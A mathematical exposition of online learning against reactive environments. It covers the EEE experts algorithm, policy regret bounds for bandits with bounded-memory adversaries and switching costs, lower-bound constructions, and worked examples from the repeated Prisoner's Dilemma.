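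The discovery can take a long time. The learner explores the cooperating expert in phase $j$ with probability $1/(2j)$, and the expected number of these explorations reaches three only in phase 616. By then the learner has played about 190,000 rounds and defected in nearly all of them.

### The general method

De Farias and Megiddo generalized the algorithm a year later as the Exploration-Exploitation Experts method, or EEE. The full account is *Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (2006), in the *Journal of the ACM*. EEE leaves two choices open: the probability $p_j$ of exploring in phase $j$, and the number of rounds $n$ in the phase. If the learner has spent $S_e$ rounds with expert $e$, counting the current phase, the update is

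$$M_e \leftarrow M_e + \frac{n}{S_e}\bigl(\tilde R - M_e\bigr).$$

The Strategic Experts Algorithm is the case where $p_j = 1/j$ and $n = n_e$. Phases grow this way until the discussion of fixed lengths.

### Matching the best average that any expert achieved

The first guarantee requires nothing of the environment or the experts. If the share of phases in which the learner explores goes to zero, then with probability 1

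$$\liminf_{s\to\infty} M(s) \;\ge\; \max_e\, \liminf_{j\to\infty} M_e(j),$$

where $M(s)$ is the learner's average reward over the first $s$ rounds and $M_e(j)$ is expert $e$'s average at the end of phase $j$. The limit inferior is the highest level that an average eventually stays above, give or take an arbitrarily small amount. It works as a floor, and the learner's floor is at least as high as the best expert's.

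Let $V$ be the highest floor among the experts and $\varepsilon$ a small margin. From some phase on, the expert with that floor has an average above $V-\varepsilon/2$, so the learner follows an expert with an average below $V-\varepsilon/2$ only when it explores. Suppose expert A once did well, but its average then falls to $V-\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and $u$, an average over $S$ rounds needs at least $Sd/u$ further rounds to drop by $d$. The fall from $V-\varepsilon/2$ to $V-\varepsilon$ therefore takes a number of phases proportional to the number in which the learner had already followed A, and all of them are exploration phases. Since exploration phases are a vanishing share of all phases, the phases in which the learner follows A are too.

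An expert that gets a small share of the phases gets an even smaller share of the rounds. With $N$ experts, $J$ phases contain at least about $J^2/(2N)$ rounds, and the minimum occurs when the learner divides the phases equally among the experts. An expert with a share $\delta$ of the phases gets only about $\delta^2J^2/2$ rounds, which is at most about $N\delta^2$ of the total. With ten experts, an expert that gets 1% of the phases therefore gets at most about 0.1% of the rounds. The learner's average reward is the average of the $M_e$, weighted by rounds, so experts with $M_e$ below $V-\varepsilon$ hardly affect it in the long run.

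Under this guarantee, if one of the experts plays a maximin strategy, the learner's long-run average payoff is at least the maximin value of the game against any opponent. De Farias and Megiddo point out that including a regret-minimizing algorithm, such as Hedge, among the experts has the same effect.

### Why the comparison uses the floor

De Farias and Megiddo report that a counterexample rules out the more natural comparison, between the learner's average and the experts' averages at the same moment. The following kind of environment shows the difficulty.

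Expert B earns 1/2 in every round. Expert A has earned 0 in every round so far, and the learner has followed B for 1,000 phases (500,500 rounds) and A for 20 phases (210 rounds). Then A starts to earn 1 per round. After nine more exploration phases, A's average is 0.52, and the learner begins to exploit it. After 65 phases in all, A's average is 0.90. But the learner has followed A for only 2,145 of more than half a million rounds, so the learner's own average is still 0.50.

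The learner made no mistake, since it switched to A as soon as A had the better record. The 0.90 comes from less than half a percent of the game. The gap would close if A went on earning 1, but the environment can return A's reward to 0 until the learner has been back on B for long enough, then start again, so that the gap of 0.4 recurs infinitely often. A's floor is still at most 1/2, B's is exactly 1/2, and the learner matches B's.

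A more serious weakness of the floor is that it depends on the learner's own past. Against grim trigger, the learner will eventually explore the defecting expert, and after that both the learner and its best expert end up earning 1 per round. The guarantee therefore holds, even though the learner could have earned 3 per round.

Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, uses "experienced regret" to mean the gap between the best expert's average reward while it was being followed and the learner's own average reward. He shows that a learner can have low experienced regret without earning a high reward. He ran four algorithms, including EEE, for 50,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a learning opponent. All four had low experienced regret, but their average rewards were very different.

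### Matching the best long-run value

The second guarantee has a benchmark that does not depend on what the learner did. If exploration never stops, so that $p_1+p_2+\dots$ grows without limit, and its share of the phases still goes to zero, then with probability 1

$$\liminf_{j\to\infty} M(j) \;\ge\; \max_e\, \mu_e^\tau,$$

where $M(j)$ is the learner's average at the end of phase $j$ and $\mu_e^\tau$ is expert $e$'s $\tau$-value, the average that it can secure after any history. In the 2003 paper the guarantee covered only flexible opponents, against which an expert's average converges to the same number after every history.

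The argument adds one step to the previous proof. Because exploration never stops, the learner follows every expert in infinitely many phases, and they grow longer and longer. By the definition of the $\tau$-value, a phase of $k$ rounds has an expected average of at least $\mu_e^\tau - c/k^\tau$, whatever the learner did before it. The term $c/k^\tau$ is the cost of a bad starting point. For $\tau\le 1$, averaging it over an expert's first $n$ phases, weighted by their lengths, gives

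$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} k\cdot c/k^{\tau}}{n(n+1)/2} \;\approx\; \frac{2c}{(2-\tau)\,n^{\tau}},$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Chance deviations average out over many phases, since the lower limit holds after every history. Each expert's floor is therefore at least its $\tau$-value, and the first guarantee does the rest.

For the cooperating expert against Tit-for-Tat, $c=3$ and $\tau=1$, so after $n$ phases the expert's average is within about $6/n$ of its long-run value of 3. After 120 phases the gap is at most 0.05, even if the learner was defecting before every phase.

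### How much to explore

Both $p_j=1/j$ and $p_j = 1/j^\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, meet the two conditions, but exploration is much slower with $p_j=1/j$, because the expected number of exploration phases grows like the logarithm of the number of phases. Over 10,000 phases with ten experts, the expected number is 9.8, about one for each expert, and the probability that the learner has never explored a particular expert is 37%. Those 10,000 phases last between 5 million and 50 million rounds.

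De Farias and Megiddo also prove a bound for a finite number of phases, which gives the number $J$ after which the learner's average is within $3\varepsilon$ of the best $\tau$-value, except with a small probability $\beta$. They split the game at some phase $J_0$ and require three conditions to hold.

- By phase $J_0$, the expected number of exploration phases must be of order $Nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to a logarithm. Each expert then gets about $u^2/\varepsilon^2$ trials, the usual price of measuring an average to within $\varepsilon$.
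- The total $J$ must exceed $J_0$ by a factor of order $\sqrt N u/\varepsilon$, so that the early phases hardly affect the final average.
- After $J_0$, exploration may take up a share of at most order $\varepsilon^2/(\sqrt N u^2)$ of the phases.

The first demand calls for more exploration and the third for less, and each schedule settles the conflict differently.

The bound is smallest when the learner explores in every phase up to $J_0$ and exploits in every phase after that. $J_0$ is then of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the second demand raises the total to order $1/\varepsilon^3$. The bound on the probability $\beta$ is a further limit, because one of its terms becomes small only when $J$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. For large $N$, the number of phases grows as $N^{1.5}$.

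If the learner explores with probability $1/j$ in phase $j$, the expected number of explorations by phase $J_0$ is about $\ln J_0$. To meet the first demand, $J_0$ must then be exponential in $Nu^2/\varepsilon^2$.

**Exploring with probability $1/j^\alpha$** gives about $J_0^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ explorations by phase $J_0$. Leaving out everything except $\varepsilon$, the first demand makes $J_0$ of order $\varepsilon^{-2/(1-\alpha)}$. The second demand adds another factor of $1/\varepsilon$, so that

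$$J \sim \varepsilon^{-\frac{2}{1-\alpha}-1} = \varepsilon^{-\frac{3-\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

The third demand is that $J^{1-\alpha}$ be at most of order $\varepsilon^2J$, which means $J\sim\varepsilon^{-2/\alpha}$. The learner needs the larger of the two numbers. As $\alpha$ increases, the first gets worse and the second gets better, so the best choice makes them equal:

$$\frac{3-\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \frac{2}{\alpha} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha^2-5\alpha+2=0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{5-\sqrt{17}}{2}\approx 0.44.$$

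The exponent is then $2/\alpha\approx 4.56$.

Because of the third demand, a constant exploration rate must be of order $\varepsilon^2$. Collecting $1/\varepsilon^2$ explorations then takes $1/\varepsilon^4$ phases, and the second demand raises the total to $1/\varepsilon^5$.

The table compares the four schedules. The second column gives the number of phases until the expected number of explorations reaches $Nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is 1,000 for ten experts, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The last two columns omit logarithms and constants.

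| Exploration probability in phase $j$ | Phases until 1,000 explorations | Phases for accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Rounds for accuracy $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up to $J_0$, then 0 | 1,000 | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ |
| $1/j^{0.44}$ | 81,000 | $\varepsilon^{-4.56}$ | $\varepsilon^{-9.12}$ |
| constant, of order $\varepsilon^2$ | over 2.5 million | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ |
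| $1/j$ | about $10^{434}$ | exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$ | exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

These orders hold for $\tau\ge 1/2$, a range that includes Tit-for-Tat. If an expert's average settles more slowly, the learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1/\tau}$ trials per expert, and all the exponents can rise.

The schedule that is fastest in theory is not the best in practice, because a learner that stops exploring can never notice that the environment has changed. It also has to choose $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ beforehand, and the right $J_0$ depends on $c$ and $\tau$, which it cannot observe. A constant exploration rate lets the learner track changes, but the continued exploration hurts its average, which only comes within a tolerance of the best $\tau$-value. With an exploration rate of $1/j^{0.44}$, the learner eventually reaches the benchmark without knowing any of these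 quantities, though it reacts to changes more and more slowly.

If the learner defects in the first phase against Tit-for-Tat, its expected number of explorations of the cooperating expert reaches three by phase 15, or after 120 rounds. With an exploration probability of $1/j$ in phase $j$, this takes until phase 616.

### From phases to rounds

The phases get longer, so the learner plays many more rounds than phases. $J$ phases last up to about $J^2/2$ rounds, so each exponent doubles in the last column of the table. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the schedule $1/j^{0.44}$, the number of rounds is on the order of $10^{9.12}$, or more than a billion, ignoring constants.

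Equivalently, the guaranteed shortfall after $T$ rounds is of order $T^{-0.11}$ per round, or $T^{0.89}$ in total, which is only slightly sublinear.

The constants make matters worse. According to one of the finite bounds, the learner's expected average falls short of the experts' lowest averages since phase $J_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$, plus a term for the early phases, plus

$$2u\left(\frac{3u+2\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \times \text{the share of phases spent exploring after } J_0.$$

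With $u=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor in front of the share is 2,048. To keep this term from exceeding 0.1, the learner can explore in at most one phase out of 20,480. These are upper bounds, and the learner can do much better. Their proofs count only what the learner finds out about an expert's value in exploration phases, but it also learns from the phases in which it exploits a good expert.

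### Phases of fixed length

For practical use, de Farias and Megiddo also analyse phases of a fixed length $L$. The guarantee then drops from the best $\tau$-value to

$$\max_e\,\mu_e^\tau - \frac{c}{L^\tau},$$

because every phase may begin with a bad history and the phases never get long enough to dilute its effect.

This loss occurs against an opponent that Chang and Kaelbling describe, which cooperates only when the learner has cooperated in each of the last four rounds. With the rewards used above, a learner that switches from defecting to cooperating earns 0 for four rounds and 3 in each later round. In a phase of five rounds it earns 0.6 on average, less than the 1 it gets by defecting. A learner with $L=5$ and rare exploration therefore keeps defecting and earns 1 per round instead of 3, however long the game lasts. It needs $L\ge 7$ to find out that cooperating is better.

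If the phases grow instead, the cooperating expert's average rises above 1 in its tenth phase, even if the learner was defecting before each of the ten. The exploration schedule determines how soon that tenth phase comes. With $p_j=1/j^{0.44}$, the expected number of explorations of the cooperating expert reaches ten after about 83 phases, or 3,500 rounds. With $p_j=1/j$, this takes about 272 million phases.

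A learner that knew $c$ and $\tau$ could do better with fixed phases. For $\tau=1$, it can choose $L$ of order $1/\varepsilon$, so that the loss $c/L$ is of order $\varepsilon$. If it explores first and exploits afterwards, the bounds for fixed phases then require of order $\varepsilon^{-5}$ phases, or $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rounds instead of $\varepsilon^{-8}$. The number of phases also grows linearly with the number of experts instead of as $N^{1.5}$. Growing phases need more rounds, but the learner does not have to know how quickly the environment settles.

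### How it does in short games

Crandall tested EEE in ten repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, against twelve opponents. Four followed fixed strategies, four were reinforcement learners, and four were expert algorithms, including EEE itself. He scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and measured disappointment, his term for policy regret when the experts may be strategies of any complexity.

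EEE was slow to find the best expert in the first 1,000 rounds. Its average disappointment against the four fixed strategies eventually became low, but it did not fall below 0.05 against all four within that time. The only algorithm in the comparison that achieved this was S, which keeps following an expert as long as the rewards meet an aspiration level that it adjusts over time. After 1,000 rounds, no algorithm had low disappointment against the opponents that learn.

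Crandall's version of EEE differed from the theory. It followed each chosen expert for a phase of fixed length, four rounds in games with two actions per player, and explored with probability $1/(10+t/10)$ in round $t$. That schedule produces about six exploration phases in 1,000 rounds, but the learner had twelve experts to choose from in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Because the phases did not grow, the results are little evidence about growing phases, although these would hardly have been faster in so short a game.

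Short trials could mislead in his data too. In the game of Chicken against S, the best expert after 100 rounds was no longer the best after 1,000, because S accepted some experts' terms only after many rounds of the same behaviour.

He reduced the disappointment by giving the learner prior information. His modification calculates from the game's payoffs how much each expert could earn, and at first the learner chooses only among the most promising ones. It considers the others if these earn less than expected. With this modification, all the algorithms he tested, including EEE, had an average disappointment below 0.05 after 1,000 rounds. The modification requires an estimate of the opponent's payoffs, which EEE alone does not need.

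### Are these regret bounds?

Arora and colleagues object that de Farias and Megiddo "forsake the notion of regret" for a non-standard formalization, and that this makes their results hard to compare with others in the field. They also object to the assumption that the learner can, at any point in the game, estimate an action's true value by repeating it for long enough.

De Farias and Megiddo chose a measure other than external regret because external regret ignores how the environment reacts to the learner, and because in some environments every nontrivial learner must make fatal mistakes.

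The objection about repetition applies fully to the guarantee for flexible opponents, but less to the one based on the $\tau$-value. The weakness of the $\tau$-value guarantee is that its benchmark can be far below what the better expert earns, even when the environment does not react to the learner's choices. For example, if two experts take turns earning 1 and 0 for longer and longer stretches, both $\tau$-values are 0, so the guarantee is empty. Yet over 10,000 rounds the better expert earns at least 5,000, and Exp3, whose regret is at most 167, earns at least 4,833 in expectation.

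De Farias and Megiddo's method, EEE, has the advantage in other environments. Against the opponent with discounted memory, its average reward approaches 3, the reward for always cooperating. The results of Arora and colleagues do not cover this opponent because they require a bounded memory.

The two approaches agree when the best expert's $\tau$-value equals the average it would have earned from the start, as it does against Tit-for-Tat. EEE's guarantee then amounts to a bound on policy regret, with the slow rate derived above. Arora and colleagues instead have the learner repeat each action for a block of fixed length and state their result directly in terms of policy regret.

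## What regret can be guaranteed when the environment forgets?

If the environment has a bounded memory, a learner that sees only its own losses can keep its policy regret to order $T^{2/3}$. This is much less than the $T^{0.89}$ that follows from the bounds for EEE, but more than the $\sqrt T$ that Exp3 achieves when the environment does not react. No learner can improve on $T^{2/3}$ by more than a logarithmic factor. Seeing the losses of all the options does not improve this rate in general, but it does if the environment reacts only by adding a loss each time the learner switches options.

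### Repeating each choice for a block of rounds

Arora and colleagues obtain this rate with a construction that turns any bandit algorithm into one for reactive environments. The learner fixes a block length $b$ and does the following in each block.

1. Let the bandit algorithm pick an option.
2. Play that option for $b$ rounds.
3. Give the bandit algorithm the average of the $b$ losses, as if it were the loss of a single round.

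The blocks serve the same purpose as the phases in EEE but do not have to grow, because in an $m$-memory-bounded environment a choice affects losses in at most the next $m$ rounds.

Let $R(J)$ be an upper bound on the bandit algorithm's external regret over $J$ rounds. The bound has to hold in a reactive environment, because the losses in one block can depend on the choice in the previous block. For Exp3, $R(J)=\sqrt{2JK\ln K}$ still works. Its proof compares the learner with one fixed option at a time and needs only that each loss estimate is right on average given the past. If $b>m$, the policy regret of the block version is then at most

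$$b\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{b}\right)+\frac{Tm}{b}+b.$$

To prove this, fix an option $y$ and let $J$ be the number of complete blocks, which is at most $T/b$. Write $\hat L$ for the learner's total loss in these blocks. Let $S_j$ be the loss that $y$ would have had in block $j$ if the learner had made its actual choices up to the start of the block and then played $y$ for $b$ rounds. The bandit algorithm works with losses divided by $b$, so its guarantee, multiplied by $b$, is

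$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\hat L-\sum_{j=1}^{J}S_j\Bigr]\le b\,R(J).$$

Policy regret compares the learner with a different quantity, $Y_j$, the loss of $y$ in block $j$ if the learner had played $y$ since round 1. After $m$ rounds of $y$ in the block, the environment's losses are the same in both cases. $S_j$ and $Y_j$ can therefore differ only in the first $m$ rounds, by at most 1 in each, so $S_j\le Y_j+m$. This gives

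$$\mathbb{E}[\hat L]\le \sum_{j=1}^{J}Y_j+Jm+b\,R(J).$$

Fewer than $b$ rounds remain after the last complete block, and they add at most $b$ to the regret. Since $J\le T/b$, the bound follows.

### Choosing the block length

Longer blocks reduce the term $Tm/b$, which comes from the environment's memory, but they leave the bandit algorithm with fewer decisions to learn from. If $R(J)=CJ^q$, the first term of the bound is $CT^qb^{1-q}$. Setting it equal to $T/b$ gives

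$$b=C^{-\frac{1}{2-q}}\,T^{\frac{1-q}{2-q}},$$

and the policy regret is then at most $(m+1)(CT)^{1/(2-q)}$ plus the small term $b$. Exp3 has $q=1/2$, so its regret of order $\sqrt T$ becomes policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The conversion makes every rate worse. An algorithm with regret of order $T^{2/3}$ ends up at $T^{3/4}$, and one with $T^{3/4}$ ends up at $T^{4/5}$.

For ten options, 10,000 rounds and $m=1$, the formula gives $b\approx 6$ and a policy regret of at most about 3,335. The formula equalises two terms, which does not quite minimise their sum. Blocks of nine or ten rounds give the smallest bound, about 3,156, or 0.32 per round. When the environment does not react, Exp3 guarantees regret of at most 679, and Hedge, which has full information, guarantees at most 107. The block version of Exp3 needs a million rounds to guarantee the regret of 0.068 per round that plain Exp3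 guarantees in 10,000.

Even so, the guarantee ensures that the learner earns more than twice as much as Hedge against Tit-for-Tat. With two options and blocks of 25 rounds, the policy regret is at most 1,258 for losses between 0 and 1, or about 6,290 on the scale of the Prisoner's Dilemma rewards. Always cooperating earns 30,000, so the learner earns at least 23,700 on average, although it sees only its own rewards. Hedge sees the rewards of both options and earns at most 11,180.

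The formula for $b$ does not involve $m$, so a learner can use it without knowing the length of the environment's memory. In a short game, however, the resulting bound may exceed the number of rounds and so guarantee nothing. This happens with $m=8$ and blocks of ten rounds, where the bound is 10,156. A learner that knows $m$ can choose $b=38$ and lower the bound to about 6,330. With this tuning the bound grows as $m^{1/3}$, so a memory eight times as long roughly doubles it. Arora and colleagues add that a learner that knows $m$ can leave the first $m$ losses of each block out of the average. The averages then depend only on the current choice, so the learner can use any bandit algorithm for oblivious environments.

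If the bandit algorithm has a guarantee against competitors that switch, the competitor may also change options a few times during the game. Each change invalidates the comparison in at most one block and so adds at most $b$ to the bound.

### Paying for every switch

The simplest environment with a memory is one with switching costs. The environment fixes a table of losses $\ell_t(i)$ between 0 and 1 in advance, and the learner pays an extra 1 whenever it changes its choice:

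$$f_t(x_{t-1},x_t)=\ell_t(x_t)+\begin{cases}1&\text{if } x_t\ne x_{t-1},\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This environment has $m=1$. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of a small investor who holds one stock at a time. The investor's trades are too small to move the market, but each one costs a fixed commission.

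Hedge makes a new random draw in every round, so with ten equally good experts it would switch in 90% of rounds. With full information, the learner can switch less often by keeping its current expert $i$ after each round with probability $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$ and otherwise drawing again using Hedge's updated weights. Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler introduced this method, called Shrinking Dartboard, in 2010.

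The change does not affect the probability of holding each expert. Suppose the learner holds expert $i$ in round $t$ with Hedge's probability $w_t(i)/W_t$. The probability that it holds $i$ and keeps it is $w_{t+1}(i)/W_t$, since the weight shrinks by exactly the factor $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$. Summed over the experts, the probability of keeping is $W_{t+1}/W_t$. The probability of holding $i$ in the next round is therefore

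$$\frac{w_{t+1}(i)}{W_t}+\Bigl(1-\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\Bigr)\frac{w_{t+1}(i)}{W_{t+1}}=\frac{w_{t+1}(i)}{W_{t+1}},$$

which is again Hedge's. The expected loss before switching costs is the same as Hedge's, while the learner draws again with probability at most $1-e^{-\eta}\le\eta$ in each round. Its regret, including the cost of switching, is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}+\eta T.$$

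The best $\eta$ makes this $3\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, three times Hedge's bound without switching costs. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds it is about 322.

The argument requires that the losses $\ell_t$ do not depend on the learner's draws. According to *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018), an environment that may react in any way and also penalises switching can force every algorithm to have linear external regret. Suppose there are two options, and the one the learner played in the previous round always has a loss of 1 while the other has a loss of 0. Staying gives a loss of 1 and switching incurs a penalty of 1, so the learner loses 1 in every round after the first. On the losses that occurred, one of the two options lost 1 in at most half of the rounds, so the external regret is about $T/2$. The policy regret is zero, because a learner that always played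 the same option would also have lost 1 in every round.

### Hiding the better option in a random walk

A learner with bandit feedback cannot avoid switching, because it learns about an option only by playing it. Blocks limit switches to $T/b$ and give the same bound of 3,156 in the running example. Arora and colleagues had no lower bound and left open whether another method could do better, or whether Exp3 needed the blocks. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir answered the main question for the case of two options.

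In their construction, the loss of option 1 follows a random walk, changing in each round by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation 1. A coin toss before the game determines whether the loss of option 2 is always $T^{-1/3}$ higher or always $T^{-1/3}$ lower than that of option 1. A learner that stays with one option sees only the steps of the walk, which are the same for both. Only a switch gives information about which option is better, because the loss then changes by one step of the walk plus or minus the gap.

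With 10,000 rounds the gap is 0.046, which is small compared with a typical step of 1. Detecting a gap of $\varepsilon$ under noise of this size takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations, here 464. A learner that switches 464 times incurs 464 in switching costs. One that switches much less often cannot tell the options apart and plays the worse one in about half the rounds, losing about 232. Both amounts are of order $T^{2/3}$. Formally, every learner has expected regret of at least $T^{2/3}/40$ on some sequence of losses.

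This proof's weakness is that the walk leaves the interval from 0 to 1, and after 10,000 rounds it is typically about 100 away from its starting point. Making the steps a hundred times smaller would not help, because the gap of 0.046 would then be several times larger than a step, and the learner could usually detect it with a single switch. Independent losses around a fixed average would also fail, since the learner could measure each option in one long run.

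Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, found a process between these extremes, the multi-scale random walk. The value in each round is the value in an earlier "parent" round plus a random step. Changing the last 1 in the binary form of $t$ to 0 gives the parent of round $t$. Round 180 is 10110100 in binary, so its parent is round 176, whose parent is 160, then 128, then 0. The value in round 180 is therefore a sum of only four steps. In a game of 10,000 rounds no value is a sum of more than 14 steps, so the losses stay between 0 and 1 with high probability even though each step is large compared with the gap.

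The learner gains information only by playing different options in a round and in its parent. At most 14 rounds lie on the other side of any one switch from their parents, so each switch yields at most 14 noisy comparisons. Dekel and colleagues conclude that every learner has regret of at least

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{100\log_2 T}$$

on some sequence of losses between 0 and 1. This settles the growth rate up to logarithmic factors, but the constant is very small. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is 0.75, compared with an upper bound of 3,156.

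If each switch costs $c$ instead of 1, the rate becomes $(cK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The construction also shows that Exp3 needs the blocks. Dekel and colleagues prove that an algorithm whose regret without switching costs is of order $T^\alpha$ must switch on the order of $T^{2(1-\alpha)}$ times on some sequence, up to logarithmic factors. Exp3 has $\alpha=1/2$, so it must switch on the order of $T$ times.

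The lower bound relies on losses that are strongly related across rounds. When each option's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir show that a learner can keep its regret barely above order $\sqrt T$ with very few switches. Their learner works in increasingly long stages. In each stage it plays every remaining option in a single run, then drops the options that look clearly worse. With 10,000 rounds there are five stages, so a learner with ten options switches at most 50 times.

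### Full information is not enough

Full information brings the rate for switching costs down to $\sqrt T$, but it does not achieve this rate for every environment with a short memory. This is because policy regret depends on the loss an option would have had if the learner had been playing it for several rounds, while full information shows only the loss each option would have had in this round, given the choices the learner actually made before.

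Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir turned this into a lower bound by delaying the losses. In their construction, the learner's loss in each round is the previous round's loss plus its switching cost, whatever the learner does now. Within a round, all options have the same loss, so seeing every loss reveals no more than seeing one. The problem is as hard as the bandit problem with switching costs, so regret is again at least of order $T^{2/3}$. This environment has a memory of two rounds, and its losses can drift outside any fixed interval.

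Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, removed both limitations. They delay only the oblivious part of the loss and charge for a switch immediately:

$$f_t(x_{t-1},x_t)=\ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1})+\begin{cases}1&\text{if } x_t\ne x_{t-1},\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

After each round the learner sees one number for its previous choice and the same number plus 1 for every other option, so it again learns only how its own choice did. When $\ell$ is the multi-scale random walk, regret is at least $T^{2/3}/(500\log_2T)$. An environment that remembers a single round can therefore force regret of order $T^{2/3}$ under full information, up to a logarithmic factor.

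The $T^{2/3}$ rate is older than these lower bounds. Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues (2002), in *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory*, studied actions with long-term effects and switching costs, and gave an algorithm with policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. It divides the game into about $T^{2/3}$ blocks and follows one expert in each. However, their learner has more than full information, because after each round it knows the entire function $f_t$, and so what it would have lost after any sequence of earlier choices. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014), in *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, call this counterfactual feedback. The lower bounds above do not apply in this setting, and György and Neu showed in 2011 that the attainable rate is $\sqrt T$.

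The lazy version of Hedge is enough to prove this. With counterfactual feedback, the learner can compute $f_t(y,\dots,y)$, the loss that option $y$ would have had if the learner had played it all along, and use these numbers to update the weights. Its actual loss differs from the number for its current option only if it has switched recently, and each switch affects at most $m$ rounds. The expected number of switches is at most $\eta T$, so the policy regret is at most

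$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}+m\,\eta T,$$

or $2\sqrt{(m+1/8)\,T\ln N}$ with the best $\eta$. For $m=1$ this is the same 322 as for switching costs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner that also knew after each round what it would have earned if its previous move had been different would earn at least 29,100 of the possible 30,000 against Tit-for-Tat.

The table shows how the best possible regret grows with $T$ under each kind of feedback, leaving out logarithms and the number of options. The numbers in brackets are the upper bounds derived above for ten options and 10,000 rounds, with $m=1$ in the third row.

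| Environment | Bandit feedback | Full information | Counterfactual feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ (679) | $\sqrt T$ (107) | $\sqrt T$ (107) |
| Oblivious with switching costs | $T^{2/3}$ (3,156) | $\sqrt T$ (322) | $\sqrt T$ (322) |
| Any environment with a fixed memory $m\ge1$ | $T^{2/3}$ (3,156) | $T^{2/3}$ (3,156) | $\sqrt T$ (322) |
| Unlimited memory | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |

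More feedback does not help in the last row, because the learner cannot recover from a wrong first move even if the feedback shows exactly what the mistake was.

### When smoother losses help

Some environments with a memory are no harder than oblivious ones, even with bandit feedback. Suppose the loss in each round is the average of the values of the current and the previous choice:

$$f_t(x_{t-1},x_t)=\tfrac12\bigl(\ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1})+\ell_t(x_t)\bigr),\qquad \ell_0=0.$$

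Each value counts half in its own round and half in the next, so the total over the game is $\sum_t\ell_t(x_t)$ minus half of the last value. Policy regret therefore differs from ordinary regret on the values $\ell_t$ by at most 1/2. The learner can compute each value from its own losses, since $\ell_t(x_t)=2f_t-\ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1})$. Exp3 then guarantees regret of about 679 in the running example, without using blocks.

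Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that the rate is $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for every linear combination of recent values. If the loss is the larger or the smaller of the last two values, the rate is at least $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. The larger value models a bad choice that raises the loss for two rounds, and the smaller one models an environment where a bad choice right after a good one is not penalized. They left open which combinations are easy and which are hard.

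Learning is also easier if the learner can change its decision gradually. In *Online Learning for Adversaries with Memory*, Anava, Hazan and Mannor consider decisions that are points in a convex set, such as the weights of a portfolio, and losses that depend on the last $m+1$ decisions. They assume counterfactual feedback and that the loss from repeating one decision is convex in that decision. They also assume that the losses are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the loss changes by at most a constant times the change in the decisions.

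Their algorithm picks the decision that would have done best so far if repeated in every round, with a penalty that keeps it from moving fast. The decision moves by order $\eta$ per round, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The last $m$ decisions are therefore close to the current one, and the loss is close to what it would be if the learner had always made the current decision. This difference adds up to order $\eta T$ over the game, and the penalty adds order $1/\eta$ to the regret. With $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, policy regret is of order $\sqrt T$. If the losses are also strongly convex, which roughly means that they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, it is of order $\ln T$. Using blocks would give $T^{2/3}$ and about $T^{1/3}$ in these two cases.

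### Sharper bounds from 2025 and 2026

Coşa and Eliáš (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, also obtain $T^{2/3}$ regret for a reactive environment with bounded memory, with a slightly better dependence on $m$ than Arora and colleagues' $m+1$. They developed their algorithm for choosing among heuristics that have their own states. It alternates between exploiting and exploring for several rounds in a row.

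*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) determines which kinds of feedback between bandit and full information keep the rate at $\sqrt T$ when each switch between options adds to the loss. The paper assumes that choosing an option reveals the losses of a known set of options. The rate is $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, exactly when every pair of options includes one that reveals the losses of both. If some pair does not, but each option's loss can still be observed by choosing some option, the rate is $T^{2/3}$.

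The condition implies a rate of $\sqrt T$ for three options in a circle, each of which reveals its own loss and that of the next, even though no option reveals all three losses. If instead one option reveals all three losses and the other two reveal only their own, the rate is $T^{2/3}$, because comparing those two requires playing the third or moving back and forth between them.

The simplest case has two options, one that reveals both losses and a blind one that reveals nothing. The learner stays with the blind option and, in each round, visits the revealing one with a small probability $\kappa$. It stays there as long as the revealing option has had the smaller total loss since the visit began, then returns. A completed visit adds at most 1 in extra loss and 2 for switching. With 10,000 rounds and $\kappa=0.01$, the learner makes at most about 100 visits on average, so its regret against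 the blind option is at most about 300. If the revealing option is better, there are rounds in which a new visit would last to the end, and the learner misses on average at most $1/\kappa=100$ of them before starting such a visit. The total regret is of order $1/\kappa+\kappa T$, which is $\sqrt T$ for $\kappa=1/\sqrt T$. With blocks, which fix the length of each visit in advance, the regret is of the larger order $T^{2/3}$.

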